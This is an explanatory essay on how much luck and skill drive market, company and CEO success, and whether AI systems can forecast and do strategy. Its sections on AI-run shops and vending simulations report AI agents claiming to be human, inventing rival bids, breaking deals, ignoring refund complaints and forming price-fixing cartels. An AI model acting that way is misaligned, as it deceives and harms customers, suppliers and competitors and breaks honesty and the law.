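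Pooling judgments works well only if people make different mistakes. In *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, Simonian (2026) warns that if many traders rely on similar AI systems, prices may increasingly reflect one shared interpretation, including its errors. A trader who could recognise those errors would then have more to gain.

Governments and companies rarely pool knowledge as well as a market does. People in a market trade one kind of thing, claims to future money, under rules that apply to everyone. Anyone who notices that a share is too cheap can buy it without asking permission, and earns a profit for helping to correct the price. An official who notices a flaw in a defence plan may have to persuade several superiors and may get no reward for being right, so the flaw can survive even when someone in the organisation knows about it.

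An investor with a small account also has few ways to win except by predicting prices, and the law forbids many of the others, such as spreading false rumours about a company. An agent trying to outmanoeuvre a government might build new technology, win allies or deceive people. The models' poor trading results are weak evidence of how well an AI could do those things.

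## How much of company success is chance

Companies face a version of the investor's problem, because most strategies require them to buy something first, such as a site, a patent or a smaller company. If rivals can see that a strategy is good, they will want to buy the same things.

### When the price absorbs the gain

In *Strategic Factor Markets* (1986), the management scholar Jay Barney argued that competition for the resources a strategy needs pushes up their price until it absorbs the expected gain. A company can then earn extra profit only if it is lucky or knows something its rivals don't. In *More on Strategic Factor Markets* (2006), Foss restates the condition, saying that a company gains an advantage only if it buys at least some inputs for less than they will be worth to it.

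Suppose a patent will bring its owner $200 million if customers like the product and nothing if they don't, and everyone in the industry puts the odds at 50%. The patent is worth $100 million on average, so competing bids push its price to about that level. The buyer ends up either about $100 million ahead or about $100 million behind. If the product succeeds, any other bidder would have made the same profit at the same price, though observers may praise the buyer's vision.

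Now suppose one bidder has done better research and knows that the chance of success is 70%. The patent is worth $140 million on average to that bidder, so if it pays slightly over $100 million, it can expect to gain almost $40 million. This edge comes from skill, yet the bidder still loses money three times in ten. Over 11 such purchases, it would have about a 92% chance of making money overall, but few companies make 11 comparable purchases. Rivals may also notice that a well-informed company is bidding and raise their own offers.

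Some resources are not for sale. A company has to earn a reputation for quality, for example, over many years. Barney's argument still partly applies, because rivals can spend those years building reputations too. The greatest gains go to companies that started early, either because they foresaw what customers would value or because they happened to be working on it already.

*The Economics of Strategic Opportunity* defines a strategic opportunity as a case where a resource's price does not reflect its best use. If a patent is worth $100 million to most bidders but $150 million to a company with a suitable factory, that company can outbid the others and gain almost $50 million. Companies probably find such opportunities more often than investors in large public companies do, because a patent or a site can be worth far more to one buyer than to the rest, while a share is worth about the same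 to every owner.

### How identical companies drift apart

In *Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (2004), Jerker Denrell showed that lasting differences in profitability are likely even among companies that start out identical. A company can therefore stay more profitable than its rivals for many years without being more skilled.

Denrell's model uses a random walk, in which each year's position is the previous year's position plus a random change. Suppose two companies start with equal resources, and each year random events shift the gap between them and are equally likely to favour either one. One company leads in all ten of the first ten years about 35% of the time, and in at least nine of them about 54% of the time, although many people would expect the lead to change hands often. The least likely result is that each leads for five years, which happens 6% of the time. A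 company that is ahead loses its lead only if the next change favours its rival and is large enough to close the gap. Denrell applied this to an industry in which companies' costs follow random walks, and found that profits could be substantially persistent.

In this model, the leading company got its lower costs by luck, but the advantage is real and will probably last into next year. A new rival would have to overcome it, but would gain nothing by copying how the leader makes decisions.

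Chance can also make a few companies enormous, much as it made a few people very rich in the "Talent versus Luck" simulation. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes models in which company growth compounds at random rates. Suppose every company is equally likely to grow or shrink by half each year. One good year and one bad year leave it 25% smaller, since 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After ten years, the median company has less than a quarter of its original size, while about one in 1,024 has grown 58-fold. As these models assume, real growth rates are hard to predict from a company's characteristics. The simplest models get some details wrong, such as how much less growth varies among large companies than small ones, but more complex random models reproduce them.

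These models show that lasting profits and giant companies can arise without differences in skill. But a model with good and bad managers could produce the same patterns, so they don't rule out such differences. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to test whether real companies succeed for longer than we would expect from chance alone.

### Long winning records

Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, tested whether chance could explain sustained high performance, using records of US companies from 1965 to 2008. Their chance benchmark is more demanding than a series of coin tosses. It applies to every company the same odds of moving from one percentile of performance to any other the next year. Under this benchmark, good years tend to follow good years, but no company has a lasting advantage of its own.

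Some companies will stay at the top for a long time even if they all have the same odds. Suppose 400 companies are in the top tenth, and each has a 60% chance of staying there from one year to the next. About four of them will stay for ten years in a row. A study of only those four would have survivorship bias.

Henderson and colleagues found more sustained high performers among US companies as a group than the benchmark predicts. This was true for both return on assets (profit as a share of a company's assets) and Tobin's q (a company's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets). So luck of this kind can't explain every long record of high performance.

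In 2009, the same three researchers checked 287 companies that 13 popular studies of business success had praised. Only about one in four had a record that was clearly better than luck would produce. One reason, they wrote in Ivey Business Journal, is that every success study they had reviewed asserted what counts as great performance without calculating how large a lead a company needs, or for how long, to rule out luck. The records of the other three quarters are too weak to support lessons about how to succeed, though some of those companies may have had real but modest skill that the test could not detect.

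Companies as a group have more long records of success than the benchmark predicts, but that doesn't prove their managers are skilled, either, since a legal monopoly or an unusually rich mine can also produce a long record. The benchmark may also underestimate luck. If a company's resources follow a random walk and each year's profit adds noise, one year's rank is a poor guide to the company's true position, and a lucky company can stay on top longer than the benchmark predicts.

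*Good, great, or lucky?* (Polson and Scott, 2012) presents another way to screen for exceptional companies, which pulls most records strongly towards the average, as a shrinkage factor does, but leaves the few most extreme ones almost unchanged. This is reasonable if extreme records usually reflect more than luck, but another model from the same year gives reason to doubt that they do.

### Why the top performer may not be the most able

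In most cases so far, better results meant higher expected skill, even when luck played a large part. Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012) presented a model in which the very best results may not indicate the highest expected skill. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, explain that results in this model depend on merit and on cumulative advantage, where success makes further success more likely. The strength of this feedback varies more between competitors than merit does, so the most extreme results tend to come from the competitors with the strongest feedback.

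As a simplified example, suppose skill has a standard deviation of one unit. Half of all companies are in calm industries, where luck varies as much as skill, and half are in volatile industries, where luck varies five times as much.

| Company's result, in units above average | Chance that it is in a volatile industry | Expected skill, in units above average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.55 |
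| 5 | 99% | 0.22 |

A company whose result is five units above average is almost certainly in a volatile industry, where luck explains nearly all of the result, so a company with a more modest result is probably more skilled.

Liu and Tsay analyze 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 music chart between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted results for their next single. The Korean performer PSY, whose "Gangnam Style" spread far more widely than anyone foresaw, is an example of how a top position can depend on exceptional luck. Chart positions also depend on promotion and changing tastes, so this pattern is only indirect evidence about merit.

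The effect occurs only when competitors face different amounts of luck. In the example above, a better result always means higher expected skill within a single industry. *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance* (2012) shows that an observer who allows for differences in cumulative advantage can judge companies correctly. It also shows that a company with a longer winning record can be less likely to have superior abilities than one with a shorter record, if early success did more to produce later success in the first company's market.

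### How much chief executives matter

If strategic skill matters, replacing the person who sets the strategy should change results. Researchers have tried to measure this effect for over 40 years by dividing the variance of companies' profits into parts. They usually start by removing differences between years, industries and companies, because some companies have more room to profit than others. For example, a tightly regulated utility can never make a fortune, whereas a computer start-up sometimes can (Diamond, 2026). They then attribute to chief executives whatever remaining differences coincide with their time in office, typically about 15% of the variance.

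Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that most of this "CEO effect" is chance. Even if luck alone moved a company's profits, good and bad luck would rarely cancel out exactly over a chief executive's five-year tenure, and the method would count the difference as the executive's effect. Fitza replaced the real profits with random numbers but kept the same executives, companies and years. The random data still produced a CEO effect of 13.3%, compared with 17.7% in the real data. After allowing for this, Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

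Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the test and accepted that the usual method finds an effect in random numbers, but they disagreed with the earlier study about what to do next.

| Analysis | CEO effect in real profits | CEO effect in random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza, usual method | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, usual method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
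| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted for the number of variables | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

The 11.0% is about what a simple count of executives and companies predicts. The method fits a separate value for each executive, and each value absorbs a little noise. The sample contained 3,627 executives at 1,399 companies, or 2,228 more executives than companies. Dividing 2,228 by the 20,348 yearly results gives 11%.

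Fitza subtracted too much by taking all of the random result away from the real one. The random data were all noise, while years, industries, companies and executives together explained almost half of the variance in real profits. Noise should therefore inflate the real estimate by only about six percentage points, which leaves about 12%, close to Quigley and Graffin's adjusted figure of 13.0%. Their multilevel model also avoids the problem, because it estimates how widely executives' effects vary without fitting a separate value for each one, so it finds almost no executive effect in random numbers.

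But Quigley and Graffin concede that they did not resolve Fitza's second objection, which is that some luck lasts as long as an executive's tenure. A new chief executive may benefit from a product developed under the previous one, or inherit a scandal, as Mary Barra did with General Motors' faulty ignition switches. A method that uses only profit data cannot distinguish such luck from good or bad leadership.

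Lasting luck can inflate the estimated CEO effect, even across many executives. Quigley and Graffin suggest that it would cancel out, because it hides real differences as well as creating false ones, but it cancels only in the average, and the CEO effect is a variance. If ability and lasting luck are independent and each has a variance of 4, executives' results will have a variance of 8, and the estimate will be twice the true effect. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method is used.

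Sudden deaths provide better evidence, because boards don't choose when they happen. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) examines 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at public US companies between 1980 and 2012. Over the four days around the announcement, share prices fell by about 1% on average after allowing for market movements, which could easily be chance. But in a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. Some of that is ordinary volatility, but prices still moved by 3.6 percentage points more than usual.

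Investors' reactions also predicted later failures. In the third of companies with the worst price reactions, failures over the next three years were 8.5 percentage points more common than at similar companies, while in the third with the best reactions they were 5.7 points less common. Prices tended to fall when a young chief executive died and rise when an old one did, especially if the person had founded the company. These results compare the dead executive with the expected successor, so they show that the choice of leader matters but not how much of the difference comes from strategy.

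Other methods find smaller effects. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* tested whether information about chief executives improves a model's predictions of company results that were not used to train it. Across 1,245 companies and 20 years, the information added little. *Contextualized CEO Effect* replies that the useful information is in text, such as executives' biographies and descriptions of their companies' circumstances. Adding text explained another 3.54 percentage points of the variation in held-out results, though some of that gain may come from the company descriptions.

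*CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025) used records of every Hungarian company from 1992 to 2022. It compared real changes of chief executive with invented ones at companies whose leader had stayed, to measure how much of the ability estimated by the usual method is noise. A better chief executive raised performance by 3%, and a worse one lowered it by 2%. The study assumes that owners make the strategic decisions and chief executives make only the operational ones, so these figures measure how well executives run a business, not how well they choose its direction.

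*Do CEOs Matter?* (2020) has the same limit. It found that companies' profits and investment suffer when the chief executive is in hospital, while the absence of other senior executives has no similar effect. A company may need its leader to approve decisions and settle disputes, even if another leader would have chosen an equally good strategy.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by teaching strategy to randomly chosen people and comparing their results with a control group's. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues did this in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, randomly splitting 116 Italian start-ups into two groups. Both groups received ten sessions of training on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether an idea was feasible. One group also learned to work like scientists, by stating why an idea should succeed,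 deriving predictions and testing them rigorously. The researchers collected data from each company 16 times over about a year.

For example, a founder might believe that restaurants will pay for software that reduces food waste. An untrained founder might ask a few friendly restaurant owners whether they like the idea. A trained founder would write down which restaurants should want it and why, decide what share of them must sign up to make the idea worth pursuing, and then approach a representative group.

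Founders who learned this method performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea. The team's explanation, published by Innovation Growth Lab, is that the method makes founders less likely to pursue a bad idea because of misleading encouragement or to give up a good one because of a misleading setback.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, extended the research to four trials with 759 firms, including the original 116. Trained founders were more likely to abandon their ideas, a result the first trial had not found. They also tended to make a few major changes of direction, while untrained founders more often made none or many. SDA Bocconi, the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that the estimated effects were similar across the trials and that the training improved performance.

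This is fairly good evidence that people can learn part of strategic skill, because deciding which product to build is a strategic choice. The training helps founders find out sooner that they are wrong, while changing course is still cheap, and it doesn't rely on accurate predictions of the future. However, nobody knows how the abandoned ideas would have done, and a year or so is too short to show which start-ups will become large companies. FORRT, a group that tracks replications, lists only one replication of the first trial, and Camuffo's own team ran it.

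### Better operations and better strategic choices

The clearest evidence that management can be taught comes from a trial that did not require anyone to choose a new strategy. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied 17 large textile firms near Mumbai. An international consulting firm spent a month assessing the management of each plant in the trial. It then spent four more months at randomly chosen plants, helping managers adopt basic practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock.

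Productivity at those plants rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the extra help had opened more plants than the others. About nine years after the trial, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted but were still clearly better managed than the comparison plants. The trial included few firms, but an effect this large on measured output is hard to attribute to luck.

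These practices were already common in other countries, but Bloom and colleagues found that many owners had never heard of them or doubted that they would be profitable. Competition had not forced the owners to learn, partly because high tariffs protected them from foreign rivals. Methods that are well known elsewhere can therefore go unused for years, which leaves room for a more capable manager to do better.

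Operational improvements of this kind depend much less on luck than strategic choices do. A manager who fixes a loom sees within days whether it produces fewer defects, and can repeat the process on hundreds of other looms. The manager also doesn't have to outguess anyone. If every mill reduces its defects, much of the benefit may go to customers because of competition, but the mills still waste less cloth.

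A decision to build a new factory, by contrast, may pay off only if rivals don't build factories too, and the owner may not know the result for years. Few owners make that decision often enough to learn from their mistakes. The founders in Camuffo's study were in between, because they made strategic choices but could break some of them into small, cheap tests.

A very capable AI agent could therefore become rich through better operations without much strategic foresight. The money would let it survive more failed bets, which would give any small strategic edge more time to affect its results. But its rivals could copy many operational improvements once they saw them working, as the Indian mills copied methods that had long been standard elsewhere.

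## AI systems that pick and run ventures

The founders in Camuffo's trials learned to test their ideas early because they couldn't tell in advance which ones would succeed. Language models may have better strategic foresight, the ability to judge in advance which course of action will turn out better. To test this, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked models and people to predict which projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money towards products that are often still in development.

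### The Kickstarter tournament

The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that launched after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned the results in training, as they might have in a stock-market backtest. The researchers collected all the forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and deposited them in a public archive before they knew the results. Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, written by GPT-5. The summaries described the product, the team and the risks, but left out the project's name and how much it had raised so far.

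For every pair of the 30 projects, each of the 19 models predicted which would raise more money. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time in case it favoured whichever project it read first. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by how many of its 870 comparisons (30 × 29) they won. The researchers also recruited 346 managers, who judged three pairs each, and pooled their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training and experience in fields such as venture capital and banking ranked all 30 projects on paper while a camera recorded them.

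The main measure was rank correlation, which shows how closely a predicted order matches the real one. It is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for random guessing and −1 for an exactly reversed order. For n projects without ties:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank errors) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose a forecaster ranks five projects correctly, except that it swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four projects are each one place out, so the squared errors add up to 4, and the rank correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8.

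| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Csaszar and colleagues say in their introduction that the best human ranked roughly 60% of pairs correctly, but the 67% in their detailed results is more consistent with a rank correlation of 0.45.

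Combining forecasts rarely helped. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a rank correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. Pooling all the people, all the models or everyone together also did worse than Gemini. Only the combination of Gemini and GPT-5 Mini did better, at 0.77, and that gain could easily be chance. However, nobody knew in October that Gemini would come first, so an investor choosing then might sensibly have averaged several models. The human-AI "teams" were averages of separate rankings, so the results don't show how well people and models would do if they discussed each project.

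### How much 30 projects can show

With only 30 projects, luck could account for part of the gaps. Csaszar and colleagues estimated how much with a bootstrap, which redraws the projects at random many times. Gemini's lead over the pooled managers is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and the winner among many forecasters usually owes something to luck. But even the average model, at 0.51, scored higher than the best investor. In a second test, on 26 new projects and without human forecasters, the models scored slightly lower, but Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the best, which is evidence of skill.

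The researchers also scored each forecaster's predicted top five by the money those projects raised, as a percentage of the money raised by the actual top five. Eleven models and the pooled managers scored above 83%, while all other forecasters scored below 50%. But two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 69% of all the money in the sample. A list missing either one could score at most about two thirds, so this measure mostly reflects whether a forecaster picked both.

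Someone who ranked every physical product above every software project, and guessed within each group, would have put about 69% of pairs in the right order, about as good as the best investor. Thirteen of the projects were physical products, and eight of these raised more than any of the 17 apps, websites and other software projects. The rule is easy to find in hindsight, though a regular Kickstarter backer might have known it already. The best models must have used more than this rule, because a forecaster using it would also have to get about 71% of the pairs within the two groups right to match their 79%.

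By 1 November, every campaign with a listed launch date was at least half over, and two were due to close that day. The project pages publicly showed how much each had raised, and ranking the projects by those totals would probably have beaten every forecaster in the study. The tournament therefore measured how well people and models judge a written description, and doesn't show that a model could beat a person who had all the public information. GPT-5 also wrote the summaries from printouts of the live pages, so its wording could have hinted at a project's popularity despite its instructions. However, people read the same summaries, and a model from a different company got the top score.

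Predicting the winners is also easier than profiting from them. The forecasters had no rivals, and their answers had no effect on the outcome. An investor who uses a model to choose start-ups may find that rivals have already bid up the price, and a company that enters a new market must expect competitors to respond. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out such interaction. The test also leaves out what happens after the campaign, when a project that raised $400,000 may still fail to deliver its product.

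### Whether AI can learn strategy

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) presents opposing views of what AI could eventually do. Felipe Csaszar, who led the Kickstarter study, argues that AI can learn strategy if people make its results checkable. A chess program improves because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but a company that changes its strategy may wait years for a result and even then can't be sure what caused it. Csaszar therefore wants researchers to build tests with clear scores, such as predicting how a product launch will go or how share prices will react to a merger.

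Csaszar expects AI systems that have a good enough score to learn from to make up for imperfect judgement by searching on a huge scale. A chess engine evaluates each position roughly but looks at an enormous number of them. A strategy system might likewise generate and rate millions of combinations of products and markets. But a search this large can also find the ideas that the system overrates most, as happened with Ataraxos's unrestrained search in Stratego. A company could reduce this risk by testing the most promising ideas cheaply before it commits to one, as the founders in Camuffo's research did.

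Teppo Felin, another strategy scholar, argues in the same collection that AI cannot do strategy at all, because it learns patterns from the past, while a strategist needs a theory of how something new could work. He imagines a language model trained in 1633 on all the scientific writing of the time. If someone asked it about Galileo's claim that the Earth moves around the Sun, it would repeat the orthodox view that Galileo was wrong. Researchers in Zurich have since trained models only on texts from before a chosen date, such as 1913, and Felin says these models restate the beliefs of their time without producing new theories.

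Felin also cites a 2025 study by Bonelli, which found that venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools shifted their investments towards companies that resembled past successes. They became better at predicting ordinary outcomes but less likely to back the few unusual companies that became enormous successes. Another 2025 study, by Gius, found that disagreement among the judges of start-up competitions predicted success. If this finding is right, a system that looks for the consensus view could miss some of the best opportunities.

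Csaszar replies that people, too, learn only from the past, and that a machine doesn't need to think like a person to get better results. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School adds that most innovation combines existing ideas. The Wright brothers, for example, built on 30 years of other people's aviation research. Lakhani also thinks critics should compare AI with real experts instead of perfect ones, and cites a study in which experienced dentists missed about half of the problems they were looking for.

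Felin responds that the number of possible combinations is enormous and most are useless. Without a theory of what might create value, a system has no good reason to try one before another. This is a serious problem when each attempt takes a lot of time or money, but much less of one when attempts take little of either. Ataraxos found new bluffs without studying any human games, but it had 163 million practice games in which to find them, and nobody could start that many companies. Csaszar's case is therefore strongest for decisions that a company makes often and can evaluate quickly, such as setting prices, and Felin's is strongest for a kind of business that nobody has tried.

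The journal's introduction to the debate, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, separates forecasting from three harder tasks: estimating the effect of a familiar action, judging an untried action by analogy, and devising a new way for a business to work. The Kickstarter tournament tested only forecasting. The introduction also describes a study of analogies by Sen and colleagues, in which people often overlooked useful comparisons but rarely chose misleading ones, while the models found nearly all the useful comparisons along with many false ones.

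The introduction also predicts that companies will hand decisions to AI first where they can measure performance, even if other decisions need deeper reasoning. It gives four conditions for doing so:

- the company can score the decisions credibly and repeatedly
- it can limit or reverse the damage from a mistake
- it can state its goal in a way that is hard to game
- it can hold someone responsible for the result

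Automated trading met these conditions early, because profits and losses are quick to measure and a firm can cap a program's losses. A merger meets few of them, because the company does it once, cannot easily undo it, and may argue for years about whether it worked.

### When everyone has the same adviser

Even an excellent AI strategist might not give its owner an advantage. In his factor-market argument, Jay Barney holds that competition for resources absorbs the expected gain from them. He and his colleagues have also argued that a widely available tool becomes a cost of doing business. If every bidder for a patent uses the same model to value it, any extra value they find will raise all their bids.

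Csaszar compares AI to the internet in 1995. Many companies had access to it, but only a few, such as Amazon and Google, saw what it made possible and built businesses that were hard to copy. Lakhani similarly expects the advantage to go to the companies that learn fastest how to use AI. Both concede part of Barney's objection, since the advantage then comes from private data, speed or imagination instead of the model. But Barney assumes that everyone has access to equally good models. A company that had a much stronger model to itself could outbid its rivals for undervalued resources until they caught up or learned to infer the resources' value from its bids.

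*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an industry in which every company lets an AI choose its business plan. Each AI has a finite list of plans, perhaps trillions. In every period it predicts the results of the plans, picks the one it expects to be most valuable, and updates its beliefs after seeing what happened. It never sees what the rejected plans would have earned.

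Suppose an AI knows that plan A earns $10 million a year. Plan B would earn $15 million, but the AI is confident that B would earn only $8 million. It keeps choosing A, which keeps earning $10 million as predicted, so the results never correct its mistake about B. If the AI had been less certain about B, it might have found a trial worthwhile and discovered the better plan.

Neshenko and Ryall prove that an industry of such AIs eventually settles into a "self-confirming equilibrium". Each AI predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly, and each choice is the best one given its beliefs, but better plans may remain untried. Profits can stay high, partly because companies have good reasons to avoid copying one another. New plans become rare long before the AIs have tried everything in the catalogue, which Neshenko and Ryall call strategic lock-in.

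A manager can restart the search by adding a plan that was not in the catalogue, but has little reason to do so if the company is already making good profits. Neshenko and Ryall assume that people can notice when something is missing from the catalogue and that present AI systems cannot, so their model doesn't prove that people will keep this role. Companies run by people get stuck in the same way when managers learn only from what they have already tried.

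Lock-in also depends on how much time and money it takes to test alternatives. A company that can try plan B in one town for a month will learn whether it works sooner than one that has to rebuild its factories first. A locked-in industry would be open to a newcomer, human or AI, willing to try what the incumbents had dismissed.

### AI advice to human managers

So far, companies mostly use AI to advise people, and the benefit depends on who asks and what they ask about. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen group could ask GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp, while the rest received a standard business guide. On average, the advice made no clear difference to revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well gained about 15%, but those that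 had been struggling did about 8% worse, possibly because their owners asked for help with harder problems. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is a poor guide to the quality of advice from current models.

An experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, also with GPT-4, had similarly mixed results. Lakhani, who worked on it, reports that consultants who used the model did 40% better on tasks that suited it and 20% worse on tasks that didn't. The consultants evidently couldn't always tell which tasks suited it.

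Better advice may not lead to better decisions if people use it badly. In a study by Kanis and colleagues, a language model helped people consider more factors but did not improve their foresight. The sociologist James Evans reports in the debate that people given one credible-sounding AI recommendation tend to accept it with little thought. In experiments by Evans and colleagues, people felt confident after such advice but were bad at telling true information from false. They did better when they watched two AIs argue opposite sides.

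### AI systems that run a business

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes the shop as a mini-fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude lost money over time, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic says employees also goaded it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

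The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools made the business profitable in its second phase, although it still had legal problems and customers could still manipulate it. Because Anthropic changed both the models and the tools, we can't tell from the profit how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

Futurism describes a similar trial in a newspaper's office, where one AI ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. They started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. In these trials, dealing with people who wanted something from the AI seems to have been harder than running the shop. Ordinary customers might try less hard to trick it than curious employees and journalists did, but a real competitor could try much harder.

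Andon Labs, the AI safety company that helped run Anthropic's shop, has since tested AI managers in other physical businesses. According to Distill Intelligence, one called Mona organised events, lost money on one of them to gain exposure, and made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales. Without costs, that figure doesn't show whether the business made a profit.

Simulations let researchers compare models under the same conditions. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, each model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may try to cheat, deliveries can fail and customers ask for refunds. The published score averages five runs, which removes some of the luck.

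In a competitive version reported in summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street. They could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, a record at the time. That is about 18% of the roughly $63,000 a year that Andon Labs calculates a strong human strategy could earn in Vending-Bench 2. The comparison is rough because Opus 5 shared its customers with two rivals, but the gap suggests that the models were still far from running a simple business as well as a skilled person could.

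The three models also had to decide whether to trust one another, which no forecaster in the Kickstarter tournament had to do. All of them bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, quoting TechCrunch). The cut reduced its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64, so Sol needed to sell only about 1.6% more bottles to make up the difference. But its rivals could see the new price and respond, and Opus 5 made the most money over the year.

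Another benchmark, by Allen and McDonald, tested language models on simulated strategic decisions with delayed results and irreversible moves. Csaszar and colleagues report that the models outperformed people. The journal's introduction adds that newer models performed much better overall than older ones, but that the newest models tested were worse at managing uncertainty. The simulation had no true competition between several players, and the models could not act as agents.

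Some of the money in Vending-Bench came from breaking rules. Opus 5 invented bids from other suppliers, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, turned down a chance to fix prices on the grounds that it was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes that model as better behaved but less successful.

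Dishonesty did not guarantee high profits, however. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, yet Distill Intelligence says that it underperformed on Vending-Bench. Price-fixing is illegal in many countries, and a real supplier who catches a customer inventing rival bids may refuse to deal with them again. Unless the simulation includes such consequences, a score based only on the final balance may overstate how much these tactics would earn in a real business.

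## Forecasting world events

De Neufville argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that anyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting what is likely to happen. For example, a government that imposes sanctions expects them to change another government's behaviour, and a company that builds a factory expects people to buy what it makes.

Language models beat investors at ranking Kickstarter projects, but wars, elections and interest-rate decisions involve many more people and much more information. Forecasting these events isolates skill fairly well because one person can answer hundreds of questions, needs no money to take part, and rarely affects the outcome.

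### Tetlock's experts

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock then collected checkable predictions from a widening range of experts, waited to see which came true, and published the results in 2005. The specialists did barely better than what Harford calls "dart-throwing chimps".

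AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed this work, adds that many of the experts did worse than chance. All of them did worse than simple algorithms, including some that just extended the recent trend. Experts who explained everything with one big idea, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", scored lower than "foxes", who drew on many small ideas and doubted their own ability to predict.

Experts had kept their reputations partly because few of their predictions could be proved wrong. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on the context. An expert whose prediction fails can also say that the event almost happened, or that it still will.

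### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters who give probabilities leave less room for excuses. Tournaments usually grade them with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that two countries will sign a treaty by June. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if they sign and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they don't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

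If the true chance of a treaty is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating makes this worse, since a forecast of 100% would average 0.20. Nobody can average less than 0.16 on such questions without learning something that moves the chance closer to 0 or 100%. A Brier score therefore depends on skill, luck and the difficulty of the questions, and two forecasters' scores are hard to compare unless they answered the same questions.

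### The superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which five teams forecast hundreds of geopolitical events, mostly between a month and a year ahead. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) explains that all the teams worked from the same questions, so none could gain by picking easy ones.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with thousands of online volunteers. According to AI Impacts, its combined forecasts beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, which apparently means its Brier score was lower by those percentages. It also beat a prediction market inside the intelligence services by 25% to 30%, even though the analysts trading in that market had classified information.

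Each year the project called the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. The best of them in the second year, Doug Lorch, had a score equivalent to 0.07 on the scale above. A forecaster who gave every outcome even odds would have scored about 0.27.

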